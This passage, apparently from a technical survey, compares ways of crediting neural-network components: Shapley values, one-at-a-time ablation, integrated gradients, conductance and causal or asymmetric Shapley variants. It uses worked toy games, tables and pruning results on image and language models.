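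Components can each have a small value and still have a large effect when removed together, as in the game with several copies of a component. The two networks have nearly the same total to divide, so the second must either spread credit over more filters or have fewer filters with negative values that cancel the positive ones. The deletion test removes copies together if they rank near the top, but it uses only the order of the values, so two networks with very different distributions of credit can produce similar curves.

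### The same ablation on both sides

Ghorbani and Zou computed the Shapley values and tested them on different images, but used the same ablation for both. A filter gets a high Shapley value if replacing its output with the mean lowers accuracy in partly ablated networks that still work, and the test checks whether accuracy falls after the same replacement. Conductance doesn't use mean ablation, so the test favours the Shapley ranking.

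In the network that outputs a + c, zero ablation ranks a first and mean ablation ranks c first. Each ranking does better than the other on the deletion test that uses its own ablation.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) defends ablation as a test of explanations, arguing that if removing a head degrades performance, the head must have been contributing causally. That doesn't quite follow, because the replacement value can itself do harm, which Li and Janson call spoofing. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) note that setting a component to zero pushes later activations away from their usual values, and they think a score should predict the effect of that shift. A harder test of a ranking is whether it still works with a replacement value that wasn't used to compute it.

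The test also doesn't show what a component does. Ghorbani and Zou learned that from the photographs that activate each filter most and from synthetic images optimised to activate it. One of the critical filters for zebras responds to diagonal stripes. One of the critical filters for dumbbells responds to people with visible arms, probably because arms and dumbbells appear together in photographs. The deletion curve would look the same if that filter responded to the dumbbell itself.

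### Removing the top and keeping the top

A ranking that does well when its top components are deleted may do badly at choosing which components to keep, which is what people who shrink networks need. Suppose A and B are copies, so that having either or both gives a payoff of 1, and D independently adds 0.4. The Shapley values are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for D, while removing one component at a time gives scores of 0, 0 and 0.4. Deleting the top two components leaves a payoff of 0.4 under the Shapley ranking and 1 under the one-at-a-time ranking, so the Shapley ranking does better at deletion. Keeping only the top two gives 1 and 1.4 respectively, so it does worse at choosing what to keep. Ties between A and B don't affect these results.

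| Payoff after | Shapley ranking (A, B, D) | One-at-a-time ranking (D, A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| removing the top one | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| removing the top two | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| keeping only the top one | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| keeping only the top two | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The component with the highest one-at-a-time score is always the most damaging one to remove alone, because that is what the score measures. Removing the top two components in the Shapley ranking does more damage than removing the top two by one-at-a-time score, but keeping only the Shapley pair works less well, because its two components are copies of each other. No ranking could be best at both tasks here, since the most damaging pair to remove is A and B, while the best pair to keep is D and one copy.

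Mishra used one-at-a-time scores to prune a 336-head language model with 1.5 billion parameters that reasons step by step before answering maths problems. In one version, a head's score was the increase in the model's loss on the tokens of its final answer when that head was removed. Because the answer already appears in the model's reasoning, this loss is close to zero whichever head is missing, and a single head accounted for 97 per cent of the total importance.

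That ranking would do very well in a deletion test, since removing the top head alone cut accuracy from 60.4 to 2.6 per cent, though Mishra calls this check preliminary. It was a very poor guide to which heads to discard. Pruning 40 heads with it left accuracy 27.6 points lower than pruning 40 with a ranking based on the loss over the reasoning tokens.

Pruning the 40 lowest-ranked heads, about 12 per cent of the total, halved the model's accuracy even when Mishra used the better ranking. Mishra scored heads by mean ablation but pruned them by setting their weights to zero, so part of the loss may come from the change in ablation method. The rest would have to come from heads that matter little alone but a lot together.

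Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, tested whether it helps to account for such interactions. They took three consecutive layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a time, kept some of the heads in those layers, set the others to zero, and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. One method for choosing which heads to keep fitted a sum of separate head scores to the results of random ablations, and a second also included interactions. A third took the best of 5,000 random sets of heads. The sets chosen with interactions gave the highest test accuracy in the early, middle and late layers. Interactions made up a markedly larger share of the fitted model in the deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

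Other evidence on keeping the top components is mixed. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) scored attention heads one at a time and used the scores to decide which weights to protect when deleting a fifth of the weights in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On science questions, the pruned model's accuracy was 70.8 per cent with their method and 43.9 per cent with a standard method based on weights and activations. On school maths, their method did worse, with 65.4 per cent against 72.1. Removing whole heads by the same scores was brittle. They did not test Shapley values.

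Some researchers now test rankings both by ablating the top components and by separately recovering them. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) does this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measures the model's confidence in its prediction. In one of its tests, a random ranking scored 19.77 for ablation, where lower is better, and 27.55 for recovery, where higher is better. Ranking heads by activation size alone scored 0.66 and 93.43. When such a simple ranking does so well, the test leaves little room to show that one that needs more computation is better.

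*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* points out that replacing selected heads while the rest of the model still runs can restore a behaviour without proving that those heads are sufficient for it.

### Scores as predictions

Shah and colleagues test whether the scores predict the effects of ablations in general, which avoids the choice between removing the top components and keeping only those. They ablate a random set of components, predict the result by adding up the scores, and correlate the predictions with the measured results over many such sets. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters, they removed 5 per cent of the filters at a time. Scores from ablating one filter at a time gave a correlation of 0.34, and conductance did worse. Scores fitted by regression to other random ablations reached 0.65.

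The regression used 100,000 ablations, but it still beat the other scores with only 20,000 to 50,000. The low end of that range is about the same as the 22,720 runs that one-at-a-time scoring takes. The regression's advantage therefore comes largely from ablating components in combination, not from using more runs.

Shah and colleagues did not include Shapley values, which may not do well on this test. Butler and colleagues report that on text inputs, where the players are words or sentences, SHAP's Shapley-based scores can predict worse than always guessing the average. The three-component game shows why this can happen. Its shares of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 imply that C alone should earn 2/3, but C alone earns nothing. The axioms determine how the total is divided among the components, but they don't require the shares to predict what a particular coalition will earn.

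### Larger language models

No study from 2024 to 2026 seems to report a rank correlation between Shapley values and one-at-a-time scores for the heads of a language model. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) uses Held and Yang's method, including their rule of stopping halfway through each ordering of the heads.

In the closest comparison, *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) treated attention and feed-forward blocks as the players. They estimated Shapley values for three models on six question-answering tasks, then removed each block on its own. Block numbers in the table start from zero.

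| Model | Blocks with the highest Shapley values | Their share of the total | Accuracy lost by removing one of them | Accuracy lost by removing another block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | attention 0, feed-forward 0 and 1 | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | attention 0, feed-forward 0 and 3 | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | attention 0, expert blocks 0 and 1 | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

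The two methods agree on the most important blocks. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Shapley estimates never removed more than four blocks at a time, all of them neighbours, and so measured something close to one-at-a-time ablation. The restriction keeps the computation small. By the researchers' formula, the 64 blocks of Llama 3 8B need about 250 evaluations, compared with 64 for one-at-a-time scores. The researchers say the restriction inflates the values but preserves their order. It can't preserve the order in general, for the same reason as with Held and Yang's cut-off. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) also limits its estimates to a window of neighbouring layers, on the grounds that removing too many layers distorts the values.

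### When the cheaper score is enough

One-at-a-time scores are enough to find a few components that the network can't work without, such as the early blocks of the Llama models and the crucial expert in Mixtral.

Scoring every filter of Inception-v3 once takes 17,216 evaluations, against up to 4.5 million for the Shapley run. But most filters have tiny effects, and a batch of 128 images is too small to measure a change of a tenth of a point. Using all 25,000 images for each filter would take about 3.4 million batches, about three-quarters of the Shapley run's maximum.

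The effects of single neurons in a language model can be too small to measure. In Mishra's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median effect of one neuron was about a quarter of the measurement noise, and rankings from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.059. For groups of 100 neurons, the correlation rose to 0.781. Single-neuron effects also did not add up to the group's effect. In all 50 such groups, the sum of the members' effects was negative, but removing the whole group did harm in 45. Treating groups as the players is therefore sensible here, whichever score the researcher uses.

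Scores from ablating one component at a time are not enough to decide which low-scoring components to discard together, or to find backups. A researcher can check for some of these problems with one extra evaluation, by ablating the top ten components together and comparing the change in loss with the sum of their separate effects. A large gap means the components interact. The check can't find two backups that both score zero, because neither would be in the top ten.

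Random joint ablations can find such pairs if enough are run. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) ranks 1,152 heads from just 200 ablations of about 5 per cent of the heads each, fewer than one-at-a-time scoring would need, and describes the result as a ranking heuristic. Each such ablation has a 0.25 per cent chance, or 1 in 400, of removing both heads in a given pair. More often than not, 200 ablations would never remove two perfect backups together, and so would miss the pair. The 100,000 ablations that Shah and colleagues used would remove both about 250 times.

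## Integrated gradients, conductance and Aumann–Shapley credit

Ablation treats a component as either intact or gone, but a neuron's activation can take any value between its replacement value and its normal one. The Aumann–Shapley rule, from economics, shares credit among players who can be partly present. Applied to a network, it uses gradients instead of ablations, so it can score thousands of neurons in a few hundred runs.

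### Players who can be partly present

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley worked out the rule in their 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*. They studied games with infinitely many players, each too small to matter alone. If so many players arrive in random order, the ones already there at any moment are a representative sample of everybody. As *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023) explains, the relevant coalitions are therefore "perfect samples" that contain the same proportion t of all the players. If I is the full set and ds is one tiny player, that player's share is

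φ(ds) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> [ v(tI + ds) − v(tI) ] dt

Economists use the Aumann–Shapley rule to divide joint costs. Suppose two customers order 5 units and 1 unit of a product, and the total cost is the cube of the quantity, or 216. If the customers are the players, the larger customer adds 125 to the cost when counted first and 215 when counted second, so the Shapley values are 170 and 46. If each unit is a player instead, the six units are interchangeable and cost 36 each, so the customers pay 180 and 36. Dividing the units further doesn't change these amounts, so they are the Aumann–Shapley shares. Sundararajan and Najmi use this example to compare the two rules and find the second result "a bit more principled" because the bills are proportional to the orders.

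When the customers order different goods, the Aumann–Shapley price of each good is its marginal cost, averaged as all quantities grow in proportion from zero to their final levels. This average is an integral along the straight path from no orders to the full orders.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied the same formula to the inputs of a network. Let F be the network's output, x the current input and x′ a neutral baseline input, such as a black image. The integrated gradient of input feature i is

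IG<sub>i</sub>(x) = (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x<sub>i</sub> dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image fades in from black, and the gradient at each value of α measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel.

The gradient at the full image alone isn't enough, because a network's output often stops changing once the evidence is strong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives the correct credit of 1, the full change in output.

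The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness and game theorists call efficiency. At each small step along the path, the gradients multiplied by the changes in the features give the change in F, and these changes sum to the total. In practice, researchers approximate the scores by adding up gradients at a finite number of points. Between 20 and 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct one, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. A wrong total reveals an error in the approximation. This check doesn't work for sampled orderings, because their total is always right.

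Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only path-based methods satisfy four conditions: completeness, a slightly stronger form of additivity, a null-player condition, and equal scores for any two networks that compute the same function. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the claim is false as stated. The claim relies on a theorem from economics about costs that never fall when demand rises, but a network's output can fall as well as rise. They repaired the claim by adding the condition that no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as the features move from the baseline to their actual values.

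The repaired theorem also gives no reason to prefer the straight-line path to the Shapley value. With absent features set to the baseline, the Shapley value is an average over n! paths that switch on features one at a time, and it satisfies the theorem's conditions.

### Conductance and internal influence

Two groups extended the idea to hidden neurons in 2018. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined the conductance of a neuron y as the part of the integrated gradients that flows through it:

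Cond<sup>y</sup>(x) = Σ<sub>i</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂x<sub>i</sub>) dα

Both derivatives are measured at the point x′ + α(x − x′). Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, proposed a simpler score, internal influence, which is the average of ∂F/∂y over any set of inputs the researcher chooses. If the inputs are the points on the path, it becomes

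IntInf<sup>y</sup>(x) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂F/∂y dα

Conductance also takes into account how far the neuron's activation moves, which internal influence leaves out.

The conductances of a layer sum to F(x) − F(x′). To prove this, add up the conductances of all the neurons y<sub>j</sub> in the layer and move the sum inside the integral:

Σ<sub>j</sub> Cond<sup>y<sub>j</sub></sup> = Σ<sub>i</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> Σ<sub>j</sub> (∂F/∂y<sub>j</sub>)(∂y<sub>j</sub>/∂x<sub>i</sub>) dα

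By the chain rule, the inner sum is ∂F/∂x<sub>i</sub>. The right-hand side is therefore the sum of the integrated gradients of all the input features, which equals F(x) − F(x′).

The chain rule gives this result only if all of the input's effect on the output passes through this layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past every block, so the conductances of one layer's heads may not add up to the whole change in output unless the researcher also counts the stream as part of the layer.

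Adding up over the input features first gives a second useful result. The sum of (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) × ∂y/∂x<sub>i</sub> over all i is dy/dα, the rate at which the neuron's activation changes as the input fades in. The total conductance is then

Cond<sup>y</sup>(x) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (∂F/∂y)(dy/dα) dα

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) shows that conductance equals integrated gradients with the hidden layer as the input, along whatever path the activations trace. This makes conductance much easier to compute. At each step, the researcher multiplies a neuron's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous step, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every neuron. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add special gradient operations to their software, and they limited one of their tests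 to 100 images because the computation scaled badly.

### Saturation and wrong signs

Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate the advantage of conductance with a network that computes y = 2x and then z = max(y, 1), with input x = 1 and a baseline of 0. They describe z as stuck at 1, with a gradient of zero. But max(y, 1) is 2 at this input and still increases with x. Their description fits min(y, 1), so the printed formula is probably a mistake. Conductance gives the correct credit with either formula.

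| Score for y | z = min(y, 1) | z = max(y, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 2 |
| Internal influence | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Conductance | 1 | 1 |
| Actual change in z from the baseline | 1 | 1 |

Gradient × activation, the Taylor score from the maximum network, extends the slope at the current input back to zero. It therefore gives too little credit when the output has flattened out by that input, and too much when the output was flat near zero but is steep at that input.

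Internal influence can also have the wrong sign. If a neuron computes y = −x and the output is y, raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. The neuron's internal influence is +1, because the output rises when y rises, but its conductance is −1.

Leino and colleagues dispute that this is a fault. They distinguish attribution, which is how much of the output a neuron accounts for, from influence, which is how sensitive the output is to the neuron. One of their axioms requires the influence of an input to a linear model to equal its coefficient, whatever the input's current value. They see no reason for influence scores to add up to the change in the output, and point out that one of the two indices of voting power that the game theorist Philip Straffin compared doesn't sum to a fixed total either.

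In the earlier example of a product of two activations, 10 and 0.1, integrated gradients from a zero baseline give each activation 0.5, as the Shapley value does. Unlike these equal credits, the internal influences show which activation to adjust, since they are 0.05 for the activation of 10 and 5 for the activation of 0.1.

Internal influence did well in a test of which neurons to keep. Leino and colleagues took a layer of 4,096 neurons in VGG16, an image classifier, kept only those with the strongest positive and negative influence on one class, and set the rest to zero. The full network recognised 14 per cent of chainsaws, and the reduced one recognised 71 per cent with no false alarms. Choosing neurons by average activation gave 21 per cent. However, they chose the number of neurons to keep by trying many settings and taking the best, and they didn't test conductance.

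### The exact link to the Shapley value

The Shapley value is itself a path integral, as Guillermo Owen showed in 1972. Suppose chance decides whether each component is intact, independently of the others, and component i is intact with probability q<sub>i</sub>. The expected payoff is

V(q) = Σ<sub>S</sub> v(S) × Π<sub>i in S</sub> q<sub>i</sub> × Π<sub>i not in S</sub> (1 − q<sub>i</sub>)

Owen called this function the multilinear extension of the game. Its gradient with respect to q<sub>i</sub> is component i's expected marginal contribution when the others are intact with their own probabilities. The Shapley value is this gradient, averaged while all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1:

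φ<sub>i</sub> = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂V/∂q<sub>i</sub> (t, t, …, t) dt

To see why, suppose each component arrives at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1. All orders are then equally likely, and if component i arrives at time t, each of the others has already arrived with probability t. The components already there are exactly the coalition S with probability t<sup>|S|</sup>(1 − t)<sup>n−1−|S|</sup>. Integrating this over t from 0 to 1 gives |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, the weight in the Shapley formula.

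In the three-component game, where the network needs C and at least one of A and B, V is q<sub>C</sub>(q<sub>A</sub> + q<sub>B</sub> − q<sub>A</sub>q<sub>B</sub>). When all the probabilities equal t, the gradient for A is t(1 − t), which averages 1/6 over t from 0 to 1, and the gradient for C is 2t − t², which averages 2/3. At t = 1/2 the gradients are 1/4 and 3/4, which are the Banzhaf values.

Integrated gradients applied to V, with every component at 0 in the baseline and at 1 in the input, therefore give the Shapley value. Integrated gradients on a hidden layer use the network's own function instead of V. At α = 0.3, they move each neuron 30 per cent of the way from its baseline activation to its normal one, whereas the Shapley calculation leaves each neuron fully intact 30 per cent of the time.

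The two methods agree if the output is a sum of products and no activation appears twice in the same product, because running a neuron at 30 per cent strength then has the same effect as averaging many runs in which it is intact 30 per cent of the time. They also agree if the output is a sum of separate effects, one for each neuron. They can differ for other functions. For example, if the output is y<sub>1</sub>²y<sub>2</sub> and both activations rise from 0 to 1, integrated gradients give 2/3 to the first and 1/3 to the second, while the Shapley value gives each 1/2.

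Sundararajan and colleagues compute attributions for min(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight path, the inputs are α and 3α, so x<sub>1</sub> is always the smaller. The gradient is 1 for x<sub>1</sub> and 0 for x<sub>2</sub>, so integrated gradients give them 1 and 0. The Shapley value gives 1/2 each, because either input alone leaves the minimum at 0 and adding the other raises it to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for a similar case, the input (5, 1), but their own definition gives 1/2 each here too.

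Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". Giving x<sub>2</sub> no credit makes sense to someone asking what limits the output, because x<sub>2</sub> could fall by two-thirds without changing the output. It is misleading for someone deciding what to delete, because setting x<sub>2</sub> to zero reduces the output to zero.

Integrated gradients can score redundant neurons better than ablation or the plain gradient. If the output is min(y<sub>1</sub> + y<sub>2</sub>, 1) and both activations are 1, either neuron alone is enough, so ablating one at a time gives both a score of 0. The gradient at the current input is also 0. Along the path, though, the output rises until both activations reach 1/2, so integrated gradients gives each neuron a score of 1/2, its Shapley value.

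Conductance departs further from the Shapley value because its path through the hidden layer isn't necessarily straight. Suppose the input x rises from 0 to 1, the two neurons are y<sub>1</sub> = x and y<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(2x − 1), and the output is their product. Both activations end at 1, so the Shapley value and a straight path through the layer would each give them 1/2. But y<sub>2</sub> stays at 0 until x reaches 1/2, when y<sub>1</sub> is already 1/2. As a result, the later neuron, y<sub>2</sub>, has a conductance of 3/4 and y<sub>1</sub> has only 1/4, even though the product depends equally on both.

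### How well conductance predicts ablations

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception image classifier with 5,484 filters. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, ablated each one alone, and measured the drop in the network's score for its top answer. They ran a similar test on 100 inputs to a 256-filter model that classifies text as positive or negative. The table gives the average correlation between each importance score and the drops.

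| Score | Image classifier | Sentiment model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Gradient × activation does best on both tests, but the tests favour it because setting one filter to zero is a small change to the network, and gradient × activation is the linear estimate of that change's effect. Conductance instead measures what the filter contributes as the whole input fades in. A high correlation therefore shows that a score is a good substitute for ablating filters one at a time, with the same limitations. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute internal influence's negative correlation to the sentiment model's word vectors, whose values are mostly negative and which internal influence ignores.

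In a second test, they counted how many high-conductance filters they had to ablate to change the classifier's answer. The average was 3.7, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten. Ablating the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the answer for only five images. They don't report this test for gradient × activation, which had just outperformed conductance.

The third test used the scores to pick the top few filters for groups of five labels, then trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone. With five filters, the classifier reached 69 per cent accuracy when they were chosen by conductance score, 57 per cent with gradient × activation and 49 per cent with internal influence. With 20 filters, conductance reached 88 per cent and gradient × activation 84 per cent. The test shows that high-conductance filters help distinguish the classes, but a filter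 can do that without the network relying on it.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested whether neurons' scores predict the effect of ablating those neurons together. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they ablated the 10 per cent of neurons whose activations differed most from the baseline, and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for the plain gradient multiplied by the change in activation, so following the path brought no benefit. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from the baseline backwards through the network by fixed rules, had an error of 145.7 and took about 15 seconds, against 564 for conductance. But DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Shrikumar and colleagues chose an output that avoids saturation, and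 warn that the plain gradient will do worse where outputs saturate.

The usefulness of a conductance ranking also depends on the layer. When Lundstrom and colleagues pruned ResNet-152, an image classifier, deleting the top-ranked filters of a convolutional layer quickly destroyed its accuracy, while in the second-to-last layer the order of deletion made little difference. They also adapted conductance to score neurons for a chosen part of an image. For a photograph of two traffic lights, they deleted the 1 per cent of a layer's neurons that scored highest for the right-hand light. The network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, and the integrated gradients moved to the left-hand light. The scores had identified neurons that handled the right-hand light, but the network could classify the image without them.

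### What gradient scores leave out

Conductance divides the change in output among the neurons of each layer separately. If one neuron feeds a second and the second produces the output, each has a conductance equal to the whole change, whereas a Shapley calculation with both as players gives each half. Because every layer's conductances add up to the same total, ranking neurons from all layers together favours layers where a few neurons account for the whole change. This may have hurt conductance when it was compared with Neuron Shapley by deleting neurons across the network. Some newer methods use gradients to score the edges between layers.

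The path also never includes a point where one component is ablated and the input is intact. A backup head that responds only when another head is ablated may stay inactive along the whole path, and its conductance would then be zero.

Gradient methods also need a payoff that changes smoothly. Accuracy doesn't, because a tiny change in an activation almost never changes the top answer. Researchers use the score or probability of an answer instead. The completeness proof also assumes a continuous function, but in a mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral, the output can jump when the router switches experts, and an integral of gradients doesn't include the jump.

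Conductance needs far fewer runs than sampling orderings does. With 100 steps, it takes 100 forward and backward passes per prompt to cover all the layers.

The scores depend on the input baseline, much as Shapley values depend on the replacement value. With a black baseline, black pixels get no credit, even in a picture of a blackbird. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives a score near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because a slightly altered picture of a microscope can score zero for "elephant" and still add its own features to the explanation.

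Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image to use as a baseline. In *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) tried several baselines when they applied Shrikumar and colleagues' formula to MonoBERT, a model that judges whether a passage answers a search query. They used 1,000 examples and measured how much more probable "relevant" was than "not relevant" in the model's output.

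| Baseline | Average gap between the two probabilities |
|---|---|
| Original text | 1 |
| Query replaced by padding or by zero vectors | 1 |
| Whole text replaced by zero vectors | 0.67 |
| Whole text replaced by padding | 0.21 |

Vast and colleagues used a baseline that replaces the whole text with padding. Blanking out only the query left the model just as confident, so there would have been almost no change in output to divide among the neurons. Even with the whole text padded, the model leans towards "relevant". To find neurons that matter for search in general, they summed each neuron's scores over all the tokens and averaged these sums over many examples from several datasets, some very different from the model's training data.

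### Knowledge neurons

The best-known use of these scores on language models is the search for "knowledge neurons", which Damai Dai and colleagues began in 2022. They gave BERT, a model that fills in missing words, sentences with a fact left out, and scored its feed-forward neurons by

Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

where w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the activation in brackets. They kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact. Setting these neurons to zero made the model less likely to give the right answer, and doubling their activations made it more likely.

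As written, this formula changes one neuron and leaves the others at their normal values. Integrating the derivative along a single variable gives the total change, so the score equals P(w̄) − P(0), the effect of zero-ablating that neuron alone. The score will therefore miss two neurons that store the same fact and can replace each other. Scaling all the neurons of a layer together would turn the score into ordinary integrated gradients, which gave credit to both neurons in the min(y<sub>1</sub> + y<sub>2</sub>, 1) example.

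Jingcheng Niu and colleagues raised a different objection in their 2024 paper "What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" They found that the same methods of locating and editing neurons also work on grammar, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. They concluded that feed-forward weights store patterns that affect which words the model produces but don't amount to knowledge, and that the thesis is at best an oversimplification. They dispute what Dai and colleagues inferred from the scores, since a neuron can change the probability of "Dublin" without storing the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland.

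## Credit along edges and paths

A network's components form a graph, in which one component's output is part of another's input, but the Shapley formula treats them as an unordered set. It averages over every order in which they can be restored, including orders that restore a late head before the earlier heads whose output it reads. Some researchers account for this graph by restricting the orders, and others divide the credit among the connections instead of the components.

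### A chain of two components

Suppose component A reads the input, component B reads only A's output, and the network's output depends only on B. The payoff is 1 if both are intact and 0 otherwise. A and B then each have a Shapley value of 1/2, and these values don't show that A comes first.

A researcher who wants credit to reflect how the components are connected can average over only some of the orders in which they could be restored. If she always restores A before B, A adds nothing because B is still ablated, and B then adds 1, so A's share is 0 and B's is 1. If she always restores B first, A's share is 1 and B's is 0.

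The two orders are easier to understand if A also writes directly to the output. Suppose A contributes 2 directly and 3 through B. The payoff is then 2 with A alone, 0 with B alone and 5 with both.

| Orders counted | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| A before B | 2 | 3 |
| B before A | 5 | 0 |
| both | 3.5 | 1.5 |

With A first, A's share is its direct effect, the part that reaches the output without B. This order measures what each component adds to a network whose earlier parts already work. With B first, A's share is its total effect through every route, and B's share is what B could do without A. This order suits someone who wants to know where the information behind the output enters the network. The ordinary Shapley value averages the two orders, so A's 3.5 is neither its direct effect nor its total effect.

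### Putting causes first

Choosing the orders by cause and effect is an idea from work on input features. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give each order π a weight w(π), with the weights adding up to 1:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>π</sub> w(π) [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

As in the ordinary formula, P is the set of players that come before i. These values keep efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom, but satisfy symmetry only if the weights are equal. Frye and colleagues give up symmetry because it requires equal credit for two features that carry the same information, even when one causes the other. Their "distal" weighting allows only orders in which known causes come before their effects, and their "proximate" weighting allows only the reverse.

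One test of the distal version of asymmetric Shapley values used a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Age, sex, native country and race came before the other eight features in the ordering. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of the model's 85 per cent accuracy, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses.

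Going first gives the cause more credit in the census example but leaves A with none in the chain, because the two use different value functions. Frye and colleagues fill in absent features with values that are plausible given the features already present, so adding sex also adds some information about occupation. In the chain, B is still ablated when A is added, so B doesn't respond to A.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, put the causal knowledge into the value function instead, and so can keep all the orders. Their payoff for a coalition S is

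v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub>) ]

The "do" means that the analyst sets the features in S to their current values by intervention, and the remaining features change according to their causes. One of the paper's examples is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, although the season affects the temperature. Suppose each extra degree adds 10 rentals, winter days are usually 6 degrees colder than the yearly average, and today is a winter day 3 degrees warmer than that average. The prediction is then 30 rentals above normal.

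| Method | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal (ignores causes) | 0 | +30 |
| Causal, all orders | −30 | +60 |
| Causal, season first | −60 | +90 |

The marginal method would give the same explanation for an equally warm day in autumn. The other two methods account for the day being warm for winter. Heskes and colleagues think the choice between them depends on the context, since people explaining a sequence of events tend to blame the root cause.

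A patching experiment gives a closely related value function. The researcher runs the network on a corrupted prompt, inserts the clean outputs of the components in S, and lets all the others recompute. In the chain, this turns the AND gate into an OR gate, because inserting either A's or B's clean output is enough to restore the chain's output. If only A's is inserted, B recomputes from it.

| Orders counted | Shares of A and B when the others are ablated | Shares of A and B when the others recompute |
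|---|---|---|
| both | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| A before B | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| B before A | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

"Causes first" is therefore not a complete description of a method for components, because the shares reverse with the meaning of "absent".

Another weakness of asymmetric values is that they can change when the analyst assumes a causal link of zero strength. Heskes and colleagues show this with a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst assumes a zero-strength link from the first input to the second, the data stay the same, but the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2. Such links are common throughout a transformer, because a head can read from every earlier layer whether or not it uses the information. Suppose a head in layer 3 and a head in layer 8 write separately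 to the output, and the output depends on having both. Restoring heads in layer order, with the others ablated, gives the layer-8 head all the credit because it comes later.

These two methods were designed for input features, and their published tests are also on features. To compute either one with the software package *shapr* (2025), the user must supply at least a partial causal ordering, and for the causal version must also specify which features have hidden common causes. A neural network is easier in this respect because its wiring is fully known.

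### Groups and connections

Two older variants from game theory were designed for human players. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen published in 1977, is for players who belong to groups, such as workers in trade unions. It counts only the orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. In the three-component game, where the network needs C and at least one of the copies A and B, grouping the copies leaves four of the six orders. A and B get 1/4 each and C gets 1/2, as in the grouped game above. If A is grouped with C instead, A gets 1/4, C gets 3/4 and B gets nothing.

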